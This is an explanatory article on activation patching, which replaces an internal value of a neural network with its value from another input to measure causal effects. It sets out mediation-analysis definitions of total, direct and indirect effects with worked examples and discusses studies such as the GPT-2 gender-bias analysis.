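# Replacing a feature's value inside a neural network to measure its causal effect

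## Networks, features and counterfactual values: the background

Activation patching is a technique for finding out what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves an intermediate value, and substitutes it for the corresponding value in a run on a second input. Any change in the second run's output is the causal effect of the replacement. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics used to estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Activation patching has become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs.

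*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A language model predicts "Rome" after the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "Paris" after a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The researcher takes the vector that the model computed at the word "Tower" in layer 20 and uses it to replace the vector at the same layer in the Colosseum run. The later layers then compute from the replacement vector, and the model predicts "Paris" even though the prompt still mentions the Colosseum.

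### Inside a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, a long series of arithmetic steps that each use the results of earlier steps. The run can be represented as a computation graph, in which each intermediate result is a node and an arrow runs from each result to those calculated directly from it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of interpretability research by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), treats this graph as the network's full causal graph, containing every route by which the input can affect the output. An activation is the number or vector at a node on a particular input. Activations change with the input, while the weights, which the network acquired in training, stay the same.

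Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four), and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it.

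A layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every position it can access and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream at the current position. An MLP works on one position at a time and passes that position's vector through many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

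In a model that generates text from left to right, each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. Replacing a vector at layer 20 therefore leaves all earlier layers and positions unchanged, and the model recomputes only what depends on that vector. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so replacing the stream at one position replaces everything the earlier layers have accumulated there, whereas replacing the output of a single attention head changes only one term of the sum.

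### What counts as a feature

This field has no settled definition of "feature". Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units of a network's representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. They prefer this to a human-centred definition, in which a feature is a pattern in the input that people can recognise and name, because networks may rely on patterns that mean nothing to people.

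A single neuron often fails to serve as such a unit because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of both cats and cars. One proposed explanation is superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them. A concept would then correspond to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons.

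Researchers can run a replacement experiment without settling what a feature is. In the experiment, a feature is whatever part of the internal state they replace: a neuron, the output of an attention head or an MLP, a direction, a subspace of several directions, or an element of a dictionary of directions that a separate model has learned from the activations. The choice affects what the result means. For example, overwriting a neuron that responds to both cats and cars changes whatever the network does with either.

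### Treatment, mediator and the do-operation

The vocabulary comes from medicine. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; the online copy of a 2001 conference paper) describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug is the treatment, recovery is the outcome, and aspirin is a mediator, a variable through which part of the treatment's effect passes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons and attention heads as mediators.

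With a network, we compare two inputs, a baseline (input 0) and a treatment (input 1). In the opening example, the Colosseum prompt is the baseline and the Eiffel Tower prompt is the treatment, but this choice is arbitrary. The outcome Y is a number computed from the output, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The feature has the value M0 when the network processes the baseline and M1 when it processes the treatment. Y(i, m) is the outcome on input i with the feature set to m. The two ordinary runs give Y(0, M0) and Y(1, M1), and running the Colosseum prompt with the feature's vector replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower run gives Y(0, M1). The direct and indirect effects of mediation analysis are differences between such outcomes.

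Pearl's *do* notation represents setting a feature to a value. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define this operation as replacing the rule that computes a variable with a constant and leaving every other rule unchanged. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example. A network with two hidden units receives the input [0, 1], computes hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and outputs −1.2, which counts as "false" because it is below zero. Setting the first hidden unit to 1.34 and keeping everything else the same changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

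The *do* operation breaks only the link between the input and the first unit. If we instead looked for inputs on which the first unit happens to equal 1.34, those inputs would differ from [0, 1] in other ways, and the second unit would probably have a different value too, so a change in the output could come from either unit.

An experimenter is free to choose 1.34 or any other number. Activation patching narrows the choice to a counterfactual value, the one that the feature would have had if the input had been different. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose that the network first adds the first two, stores that sum at some internal location, and then adds the third. Let the baseline be (1, 2, 3) and the treatment (4, 5, 6), and let the feature be the content of the location, so that M0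 is 3 and M1 is 9. The possible runs are these:

| Run | Calculation | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Y(0, M0), baseline untouched | 3 + 3 | 6 |
| Y(1, M1), treatment untouched | 9 + 6 | 15 |
| Y(0, M1), treatment value in the baseline run | 9 + 3 | 12 |
| Y(1, M0), baseline value in the treatment run | 3 + 6 | 9 |

The hypothesis about the stored partial sum predicts the 12 exactly, even though 12 is not the correct sum for either input.

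### Why decoding a feature is not enough

An easier way to look for a partial sum inside a network is to train a probe, a small model, often a linear classifier, that learns to predict some property from the network's activations. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples, the activations carry information about it, but the network may not use that information.

Geiger and colleagues prove the point with a second adding network in the appendix of their 2021 paper. It has three hidden units. The first holds the sum of the first two inputs, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the last input. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output copies the second unit and the other two don't affect it. A probe on the first unit recovers the partial sum perfectly. On the input (1, 2, 3), that unit holds 3. Replacing this with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), leaves the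 output at 6, whereas a network that used the partial sum would output 12. The two adding networks give the same output on every input, and a probe recovers the partial sum from both, so only the intervention distinguishes them.

A constructed example shows that the gap is possible but not that it is common. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) provides evidence from a trained model. The researchers studied BERT, an early transformer, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "elms" for "trees". A simple algorithm solves the task by determining which word is more general and reversing the answer if the sentence contains "not". Probes could decode the relation between the words at 34 of the 36 internal locations the researchers examined, but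 this does not show that BERT uses the relation at all 34.

They then took the most promising location and ran about seven million replacements there, one for every pair of examples in their dataset. BERT's outputs changed as the algorithm predicts within four groups of examples, the largest of which contained 98 of the 2,678 examples. They estimate that chance would almost never produce a group of even 20, so the match is real, but it is much more modest than the probes suggested. They tested only one location this thoroughly and used a shortcut to search for the groups, so larger groups, or other locations that matter, may exist.

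Reading can also mislead in the other direction. Lincroft and colleagues applied the model's final scoring step directly to the layer-20 vector at "Tower". This technique, called the logit lens, shows which words an intermediate state is closest to. "France" came first and "Paris" third, but when this vector was placed in the Colosseum run, the model predicted "Paris". A readout at layer 20 doesn't include the processing that later layers do.

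### Why networks are good experimental subjects

Medical researchers cannot run most of the comparisons above. A patient who took one drug might have fared differently on another, but nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. A randomised trial can still estimate a drug's average effect by comparing the average outcomes of two groups.

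Randomisation alone is not enough to measure the effect that passes through a mediator. To observe the counterpart of Y(0, M1), a doctor would have to withhold the drug from each patient but give them exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken *on* the drug. The doctor can learn that amount only by giving them the drug, and then they no longer count as untreated. Pearl reports that the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland pointed out in 1992 that the experiment would have to use the same people twice. Much of the literature on mediation concerns the assumptions under which one can estimate the quantity anyway.

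Computing a counterfactual value for a network takes one saved value and one more run. The first run doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't affect how the network processes the second input. Vig and colleagues note that they can produce the output under any intervention they can think of, and Geiger and colleagues call networks "completely closed and controlled systems", in which everything relevant can be observed. Brains and economies cannot be observed and controlled this completely, and neither can the subjects of most other sciences.

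An experiment on one pair of prompts gives an exact result for that pair, but a claim about the network in general still depends on a sample of pairs, much as a trial's conclusion depends on a sample of patients. Perfect access to every neuron is also not the same as understanding the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe that, in one sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. The difficulty is finding a description that a person can follow and that is still true of the network.

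### Origins and names

Robins and Greenland gave the counterfactual analysis of direct and indirect effects in 1992. A direct effect is what remains when one holds the mediator fixed, but one can't isolate an indirect effect the same way, because holding a variable fixed can't block the direct path and leave the indirect one. Pearl solved this problem in a 2001 paper by withholding the treatment and giving the mediator the value it would have had under treatment, which is what happens in the Colosseum run.

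Researchers were changing activations inside networks before they adopted this framework. Mueller and colleagues trace the practice to around 2017 and 2018, when some groups forced individual neurons on or off and Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to decide how to alter a language model's internal state. Researchers developed systematic versions in 2020. Vig and colleagues measured how much individual neurons and attention heads mediate gender bias in language models, and Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced the interchange intervention to check whether a network follows a given algorithm.

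Several communities then named the same operation, or nearly the same one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives causal mediation analysis, causal tracing and interchange intervention as other names for activation patching. That is fair as a guide to the literature, but the terms do not always match in detail:

| Name | Value written in | Run that receives it |
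| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching, interchange intervention | the feature's value on another input | an ordinary run on either input |
| Causal tracing, in its original sense | the feature's value on the intact prompt | a run on the same prompt with random noise added to its token vectors |
| Resample ablation | the feature's value on another input, drawn from a chosen set | an ordinary run on the prompt under study |
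| Mean or zero ablation | an average over many inputs, or zeros | an ordinary run on the prompt under study |
| Steering | typically the current value plus a chosen vector | an ordinary run on the prompt under study |

"Causal tracing" is the most confusing name. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 for the version with random noise, and others have since applied it to any experiment that restores values from an intact prompt in a run on an altered one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against using the name. "Resample ablation", which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) credits to Chan and colleagues, emphasises what the network loses when a value from another run replaces its own. "Causal mediation analysis" is properly the name of the whole framework, including its definitions of effects, and activation patching is the operation used to measure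 those effects.

The two inputs also have several names. The run that supplies the value is usually called the "source". Geiger and colleagues call the run that receives it the "base", Heimersheim and Nanda call it the "destination", and Lincroft and colleagues call it the "target". In Y(0, M1), the source is input 1 and the base is input 0. The terms "clean" and "corrupted" are also common, but they describe the prompts themselves, and either prompt can be the source.

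Some authors use "activation patching" for almost any edit to an activation, including edits close to steering, which aims to push the model towards some behaviour. Geiger and colleagues mention these looser uses in their 2023 paper but treat the term as a synonym of interchange intervention. The narrow sense is the useful one for measuring mediation, because a steering vector can give a feature a value that no input in the comparison produces. The resulting change in output, however large, then does not estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through that feature.

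## The runs that measure total, direct and indirect effects

A replacement experiment on one feature can compare up to four runs. In each run, the input is either the baseline or the treatment, and the feature has either its baseline value M0 or its treatment value M1.

| | Feature at M0 | Feature at M1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline input | Y(0, M0) | Y(0, M1) |
| Treatment input | Y(1, M0) | Y(1, M1) |

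Two of these runs, Y(0, M0) and Y(1, M1), need no replacement because the feature already has the value that the network would compute for it. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, use the term composition assumption for the idea that setting a mediator to the value it would have had anyway leaves the outcome unchanged. This holds by construction in a network, which gives experimenters an easy way to check their code. If writing a feature's own value back into a run changes the output, the code has a bug. The other two runs, Y(0, M1) and Y(1, M0), require a replacement because they combine one input with the feature value from the other.

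The effects are differences between runs:

- The total effect is Y(1, M1) − Y(0, M0), the change in the output when the whole input changes.
- The pure indirect effect is Y(0, M1) − Y(0, M0), the change when the baseline run receives the feature's treatment value.
- The total indirect effect is Y(1, M1) − Y(1, M0), the part of the outcome that disappears when the treatment run receives the feature's baseline value.
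- The pure direct effect is Y(1, M0) − Y(0, M0), the change when the input changes but the feature keeps its baseline value.
- The total direct effect is Y(1, M1) − Y(0, M1), the change when the input changes and the feature has its treatment value throughout.

In the table, the indirect effects run along the rows, because the input stays the same and only the feature changes. The top row gives the pure indirect effect, and the bottom row gives the total indirect effect. The direct effects run down the columns, and the total effect runs along the diagonal. Steen and Vansteelandt trace the words "pure" and "total" to the 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland.

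Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Pearl cites a birth-control pill that doctors suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents some thrombosis, because it prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk. The total effect can therefore be close to zero even when the direct and indirect effects are both large.

### Natural and controlled effects

In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches that lead patients to take extra aspirin. The pure direct effect is the improvement a patient would get from the drug if they took only as much aspirin as they do without the drug. A manufacturer planning to eliminate the headaches needs to know this effect, because the drug might not work without the extra aspirin. The pure indirect effect is the improvement from giving the patient the extra aspirin without the drug. The total indirect effect is how much of the improvement a patient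 on the drug would lose if they went back to their old amount of aspirin.

Pearl calls such effects *natural* because the mediator has the value it would have had for that patient, either with or without the treatment. To measure a *controlled* effect, the experimenter picks the value, such as one aspirin tablet a day for everyone, and compares recovery with and without the drug. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during the treatment needs the controlled effects with and without aspirin.

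The natural and controlled direct effects can differ for the same person. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if they take the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. With recovery written as 1, Y(1, M1) is 1 and the other three outcomes are 0. The natural direct effect is 0, because this patient takes no aspirin when untreated, and the drug does nothing without it. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at one tablet is 1.

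For a single pair of prompts, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect at m = M0, because the feature has only one baseline value. The distinction matters when a researcher averages over many pairs, because a natural effect uses each pair's own M0, while a controlled effect sets the feature to the same value every time. If the researcher sets a feature to zero on both inputs and compares the outputs, the result is a controlled direct effect. It measures how the rest of the network responds to the change of input when the feature is switched off, even if the feature is never zero on real text. Pearl shows that in the simplest models the average natural direct effect is an average of controlled ones, weighted by how often the mediator takes each value without treatment.

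Indirect effects have only a natural version, because holding a mediator fixed blocks the indirect path and leaves the direct one open. Pearl illustrates the indirect effect with hiring. Suppose a law stops employers from learning an applicant's gender, and nothing else reveals it. Any remaining difference in hiring between men and women must come through their qualifications, and the size of that difference is the indirect effect. The direct effect matches the test an American court set out in 1996 for discrimination cases, which is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same".

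### A worked example

The total, direct and indirect effects all differ in a small network with an input *x* that is 0 or 1, a feature *m* = 2*x*, and a second route *b* = *x* that bypasses the feature. The output is *y* = ReLU(*m* + *b* − 1), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many networks apply ReLU or a similar function between layers. The baseline is *x* = 0 and the treatment is *x* = 1, so M0 is 0 and M1 is 2.

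| Run | *m* | *b* | *m* + *b* − 1 | *y* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y(0, M0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Y(0, M1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(1, M0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y(1, M1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The total effect is 2 − 0 = 2. The feature carries half of it as measured by the pure indirect effect (1 − 0 = 1), and all of it as measured by the total indirect effect (2 − 0 = 2). Both figures are correct, because the two measures differ only in which run receives the replacement.

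The ReLU causes the difference. Moving the feature from M0 to M1 always adds 2 to the sum inside the brackets. In the baseline run, the sum rises from −1 to 1, but the ReLU's output rises only from 0 to 1 because the ReLU turns negative sums into zero. In the treatment run, the bypass has already brought the sum to zero, so the ReLU's output rises by the full 2.

The bypass affects the output even though the pure direct effect is 0 − 0 = 0. With the feature at its treatment value, the bypass raises the output from 1 to 2, so the total direct effect is 1. The controlled direct effect depends on the value *m* at which we fix the feature. It is 0 at *m* = 0, 0.5 at *m* = 0.5, and 1 when *m* is 1 or more.

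Without the ReLU, the output would be *m* + *b* − 1 and the four runs would give −1, 1, 0 and 2. The total effect would be 3, both indirect effects would be 2 and both direct effects would be 1. The indirect effect would be two thirds of the total effect whichever run we replaced the feature's value in.

### How the effects add up

The total effect always equals the pure direct effect plus the total indirect effect. To prove this, take the total effect, subtract Y(1, M0) and add it back:

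Y(1, M1) − Y(0, M0) = [Y(1, M1) − Y(1, M0)] + [Y(1, M0) − Y(0, M0)]

The first bracket is the total indirect effect and the second is the pure direct effect. The proof relies on no property of the network, so the result holds for any architecture, feature and numerical outcome. It also holds for averages over many pairs of inputs, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

Using Y(0, M1) as the intermediate run instead gives a second split of the total effect, into the pure indirect effect and the total direct effect. Both splits are routes through the table of runs from the top left corner to the bottom right, one going down and then across, the other across and then down. In the ReLU example, the total effect of 2 splits into 0 + 2 along the first route and 1 + 1 along the second.

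The two pure effects are the *first* steps of the two routes, so adding them together does not generally reach the far corner. The shortfall is the interaction, which is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect. Written out in full, it is

Y(1, M1) − Y(0, M1) − Y(1, M0) + Y(0, M0)

and the total effect is the sum of the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and this term. The interaction in the ReLU example is 1. It can also make up the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from a book by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and the two then attack the disease together. The drug does nothing without the activated proteins, and the proteins do nothing without the drug. Both pure effects are zero, yet the treatment works.

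Recent papers still treat the total effect as if it were always the sum of the two pure effects. An appendix of *CausalPrune* (2026), which uses mediation analysis to choose the tokens that a vision-language model can drop, defines both effects as Pearl does and then states that they sum to the total effect under "cross-world independence". Under this statistical assumption, the outcome a person would have at a given mediator value is independent of the mediator value that person would have under the other treatment. Steen and Vansteelandt explain how the assumption lets researchers estimate natural effects from data in which nobody experiences both treatments, but it doesn't affect whether the effects add up. Nothing in the ReLU example is random, so the independence holds trivially, yet the total effect is 2 and the two pure effects sum to 1.

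By Pearl's theorem, the total effect of going from baseline to treatment equals the natural direct effect of that change minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. In the ReLU example, the direct effect is 0 and the reverse indirect effect is Y(1, M0) − Y(1, M1) = −2, so the total effect is 0 − (−2) = 2. In a linear model, reversing the change changes an effect's sign but not its size. The pure indirect effect therefore equals the total indirect effect, and adding it to the direct effect gives the total effect.

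Some researchers measure effects as ratios instead of differences. Steen and Vansteelandt show that the total effect, Y(1, M1) / Y(0, M0), is then the product of the direct effect, Y(1, M0) / Y(0, M0), and the indirect effect, Y(1, M1) / Y(1, M0).

### Noising and denoising

Interpretability researchers more often describe their experiments in terms of a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour they want to explain, and a corrupted prompt, altered so that the behaviour changes or disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish denoising, which copies a feature's value from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns, from noising, which copies the value from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks down.

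If the clean prompt is the treatment, denoising produces Y(0, M1) and measures the pure indirect effect, while noising produces Y(1, M0) and measures the total indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) sets out this correspondence formally and reports that noising is now the default way to score a transformer component. In the ReLU example, with *x* = 1 as the clean input, denoising the feature restores half of the output, and noising it removes the whole output.

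Each replacement run also gives a direct effect without any further runs. Comparing Y(1, M0) with the treatment run gives the total indirect effect, and comparing it with the baseline run gives the pure direct effect. Comparing Y(0, M1) with the baseline run gives the pure indirect effect, and comparing it with the treatment run gives the total direct effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a feature is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. They illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" in response to the combination. The corrupted prompts consist of random words.

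Noising either the head's output or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the head's output alone, by restoring its clean value, has no effect, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Denoising the neuron restores the behaviour completely, because the neuron's clean value already includes the contribution of everything before it. The head therefore has a pure indirect effect of zero, so a researcher who only denoised would miss it, but its total indirect effect equals the total effect. For the neuron, both indirect effects equal the total effect.

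Either input can serve as the treatment. If we swap the labels in the ReLU example, so that *x* = 1 becomes the baseline, the total effect changes from 2 to −2. In the old notation, the new pure indirect effect is Y(1, M0) − Y(1, M1) = −2, which is the negative of the old *total* indirect effect. The new total indirect effect is Y(0, M0) − Y(0, M1) = −1, which is the negative of the old *pure* indirect effect. The interaction is still 1, because swapping the two inputs leaves its formula unchanged.

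Relabelling exchanges the names of the two indirect effects and reverses their signs, but it doesn't change the four runs. Noising, which inserts a value from the altered prompt into the clean run, therefore measures the total indirect effect only if the clean prompt is the treatment. Some researchers treat the clean prompt as the baseline and the alteration as the treatment, and for them noising measures the pure indirect effect. To interpret a published score, a reader has to know which run received the value and which run it was compared with.

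### Conflicting names

The name alone often doesn't identify the quantity, because the literature uses "natural indirect effect" for both the pure and the total indirect effect. Pearl's formula keeps the treatment at its baseline level, so his natural indirect effect is the pure one. Steen and Vansteelandt say they adopt Pearl's terminology, but their formula keeps the treatment switched on, so their natural indirect effect is the total one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the same formula as Steen and Vansteelandt, cite Pearl for it, and note the discrepancy in a footnote. They chose this convention because noising is the more common experiment. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, follows the same convention.

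Other papers use their own names for these effects. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) studies how language models pick up a task, such as giving antonyms, from a few examples in the prompt. The corrupted prompt contains wrong pairs, such as "House" and "Cold" instead of "Hot" and "Cold". The researchers insert an attention head's average value over clean prompts into the corrupted run, and they call the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer the "causal indirect effect". This is close to a pure indirect effect, but the inserted value is an average and may not occur on any single prompt.

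| Source | Y(0, M1) − Y(0, M0) | Y(1, M1) − Y(1, M0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robins and Greenland | pure indirect effect | total indirect effect |
| Pearl | natural indirect effect | no separate name |
| Vig and colleagues | natural indirect effect | no separate name |
| Steen and Vansteelandt | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
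| Heimersheim and Nanda, with the clean prompt as treatment | result of denoising | result of noising |
| *Causality ≠ Invariance* | causal indirect effect, with an averaged M1 | not measured |

"Total effect" and "direct effect" also have a second meaning. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) uses them for the effects of a component inside the network, rather than of the input. The component's total effect on a later component is the whole change that replacing its value causes there, and its direct effect is the part of that change that doesn't pass through other components in between. If the later component is the output, this total effect is called an indirect effect of the input in mediation analysis.

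### The first large application: gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to language models in 2020. They studied GPT-2, a family of models from 2019 whose largest member has about 1.6 billion parameters. Those models are now mainly of historical interest, but many later studies use the same design. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the shorter version of the paper, presented at NeurIPS 2020, covers where in the network the effects are located. The longer version also covers how the effects combine.

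The simplest example is the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%. The outcome is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it, which here is about 0.14. An unbiased model would have a ratio of 1. The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man", which changes the probabilities to 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", a ratio of 13.1.

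They divide every effect by the baseline ratio because that ratio varies greatly between examples. The total effect in the example is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Their natural indirect effect is Y(0, M1) / Y(0, M0) − 1, which is the pure indirect effect as a multiple of the baseline outcome. To compute it for a neuron, they run the nurse prompt with that neuron set to its value on the man prompt.

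The experiments on neurons used 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse cried because", made by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. For professions that people associate with men, the treatment replaces the profession with "woman". The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a copy of the model with random weights, so the bias comes from training. The total effect correlated moderately with ratings of how strongly people associate each profession with a gender (0.35 to 0.45 across models, after taking logarithms).

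The experiments on attention heads used longer sentences from two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the possible continuations are "was caring", which suits the nurse, and "was screaming", which suits the farmer. The treatment changes "she" to "he". The feature is the set of weights that a head assigns to the earlier words when it processes the pronoun. The researchers replaced these weights and left the rest of the head's computation alone.

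Total effects on these Winobias sentences were much smaller, averaging 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 1.05 in the largest model. Before averaging, the researchers dropped the examples with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. In GPT-2 small this left 87 of 160 sentences, and without the selection the average was 0.12. The findings about heads therefore describe sentences on which the model shows the bias.

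#### Where the effects are located

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and most of them had almost no indirect effect on Winobias. The researchers built a group of heads by repeatedly adding the one that raised the joint effect most. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of replacing all 144 at once, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5 of the model's 12. In the copy with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads.

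Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, and replacing all 144 heads gives the net result of those that increase the bias and those that counteract it. Ten heads that increase the bias can match that net result even if others have sizeable effects that cancel out.

Replacing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of replacing all of them. Here a "neuron" is one number in the vector that represents a word at a given layer, and the researchers replaced only neurons at the profession word. More than half of that 4% were in the initial word vectors or the first layer. This is unsurprising because the prompts differ in a single word, and the initial vector of that word contains everything that distinguishes "nurse" from "man".

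The researchers also tried a gender-neutral treatment, which substitutes "person" and measures the probability of "they". The effects were much smaller, averaging between 7.5 and 12.5 in four versions of GPT-2. In the medium-sized model, where they examined individual neurons, the effect was spread much more evenly across the layers. They conclude that GPT-2 had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. They acknowledge that the measure is imperfect because the probability of "they" also includes its use for a group of people.

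#### How the effects combine

Replacing neurons one at a time gave very small effects, and even their sum came nowhere near the effect of replacing all neurons together:

| Version of GPT-2 | Parameters | Sum of single-neuron effects | Effect of all neurons together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distilled | 82 million | 6.8 | 130.9 |
| Small | 117 million | 4.0 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 345 million | 3.5 | 116.0 |
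| Large | 774 million | 2.1 | 96.9 |
| Extra-large | 1,558 million | 2.9 | 225.2 |

The last column is the total effect. The two prompts differ only at the profession word, so replacing every neuron there, including the initial word vector, turns the nurse run into the man run. The finding is that the sums are small, which Vig and colleagues interpret as synergy, meaning that neurons amplify one another's effects.

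Part of the gap may come from using ratios. Suppose that ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, regardless of what the others do. Each has an effect of 0.6 alone, so their separate effects add up to 6. Together they multiply the ratio by about 110, for a joint effect of about 109. If the outcome were the logarithm of the ratio, the ten effects would add up exactly. The figures in the table are therefore consistent with GPT-2's neurons contributing independently on a logarithmic scale, but they don't prove it.

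Attention heads behaved differently, with the sum of their separate effects on Winobias differing from the joint effect by between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the model. The pure direct and pure indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because this isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear model. They proved that the sum equals the total effect whenever the two indirect effects are equal, meaning the interaction is zero. They then compared the two indirect effects for every head on every Winobias example, and a line fitted to the points had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00 (R² = 0.78). The two effects agree well on average, but the scatter around the line shows that they can differ for individual heads on individual sentences.

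Effects this small are more likely to be nearly additive. If two heads each multiply the ratio by 1.1, together they multiply it by 1.21, close to the 1.2 predicted by adding their effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that changing "she" to "he" alters the network's internal state only slightly, which limits how large the interaction can be. The agreement did not hold in every version of the task. When they ranked attention heads on the gender-bias task by pure indirect effect and again by total indirect effect, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.603, low enough that many heads may have ranked differently.

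The results partly held in other models. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which like GPT-2 are autoregressive (they predict tokens one at a time from those already given), had the same concentration of effects in a few heads and the same near-additivity. BERT and its relatives fill in missing words instead, so there is no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words, and the researchers tried six. In the large version of BERT, the effects were concentrated in a few heads under one scoring scheme and spread out under another, so the finding depended on the scoring scheme as well as the model.

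Researchers now use the same design on far larger models that process images as well as text. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that a handful of attention heads mediate nearly the whole effect in LLaVA and InternVL, and that different tasks depend on different heads. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports a similar concentration in Gemma-4 and other recent models on puzzles that require abstract reasoning. Setting the three strongest heads of one Gemma-4 model to zero reduced the accuracy of its immediate answers to chance. With those heads still set to zero, the model was right every time when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, so it could reach the answer without them.

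## How replacing a feature's value differs from changing the input

The simplest causal experiment on a network is to change the input and run the network again. This measures the total effect of the change, but not how much of that effect takes each route through the network. Replacing a feature's value is meant to separate the effect by route.

Vig and colleagues use the prompts "The nurse said that" and "The man said that". Changing "nurse" to "man" changes the initial vector at the second word. Every layer then produces a different vector at that position, and attention heads carry the difference to "said" and "that". Only the vectors at "The" stay the same, because it comes before the edit.

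Suppose a researcher instead leaves "nurse" in the prompt but sets one layer-5 neuron at the second word to its value from the "man" run. The first four layers process "nurse" as usual, and the later layers receive a vector that differs from the one in the "nurse" run only at that neuron.

| Part of the run | Input edited | One neuron replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second word | man | nurse |
| Layers before the neuron | man values | nurse values |
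| The chosen neuron | man value | man value |
| Other neurons in its layer | man values | nurse values |
| Later layers | respond to the man values | respond to the mixture |

The chosen neuron has the same value in both columns. Editing the input also changes other values in the network, so the neuron's contribution to the output is mixed with theirs. If we replace only the neuron's value, any change in the output must have started at that neuron.

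### When the two interventions give the same output

The difference between the two interventions disappears if the researcher replaces enough of the network. Suppose that every path from the input to the output passes through the replaced set of features. The output then depends on the input only through the values of that set, so we can write it as g(m), with no separate term for the input. It follows that

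Y(0, M1) = g(M1) = Y(1, M1) and Y(1, M0) = g(M0) = Y(0, M0).

Replacing the whole set in the baseline run therefore gives the same output as running the edited input. Both indirect effects equal the total effect, and both direct effects and the interaction are zero.

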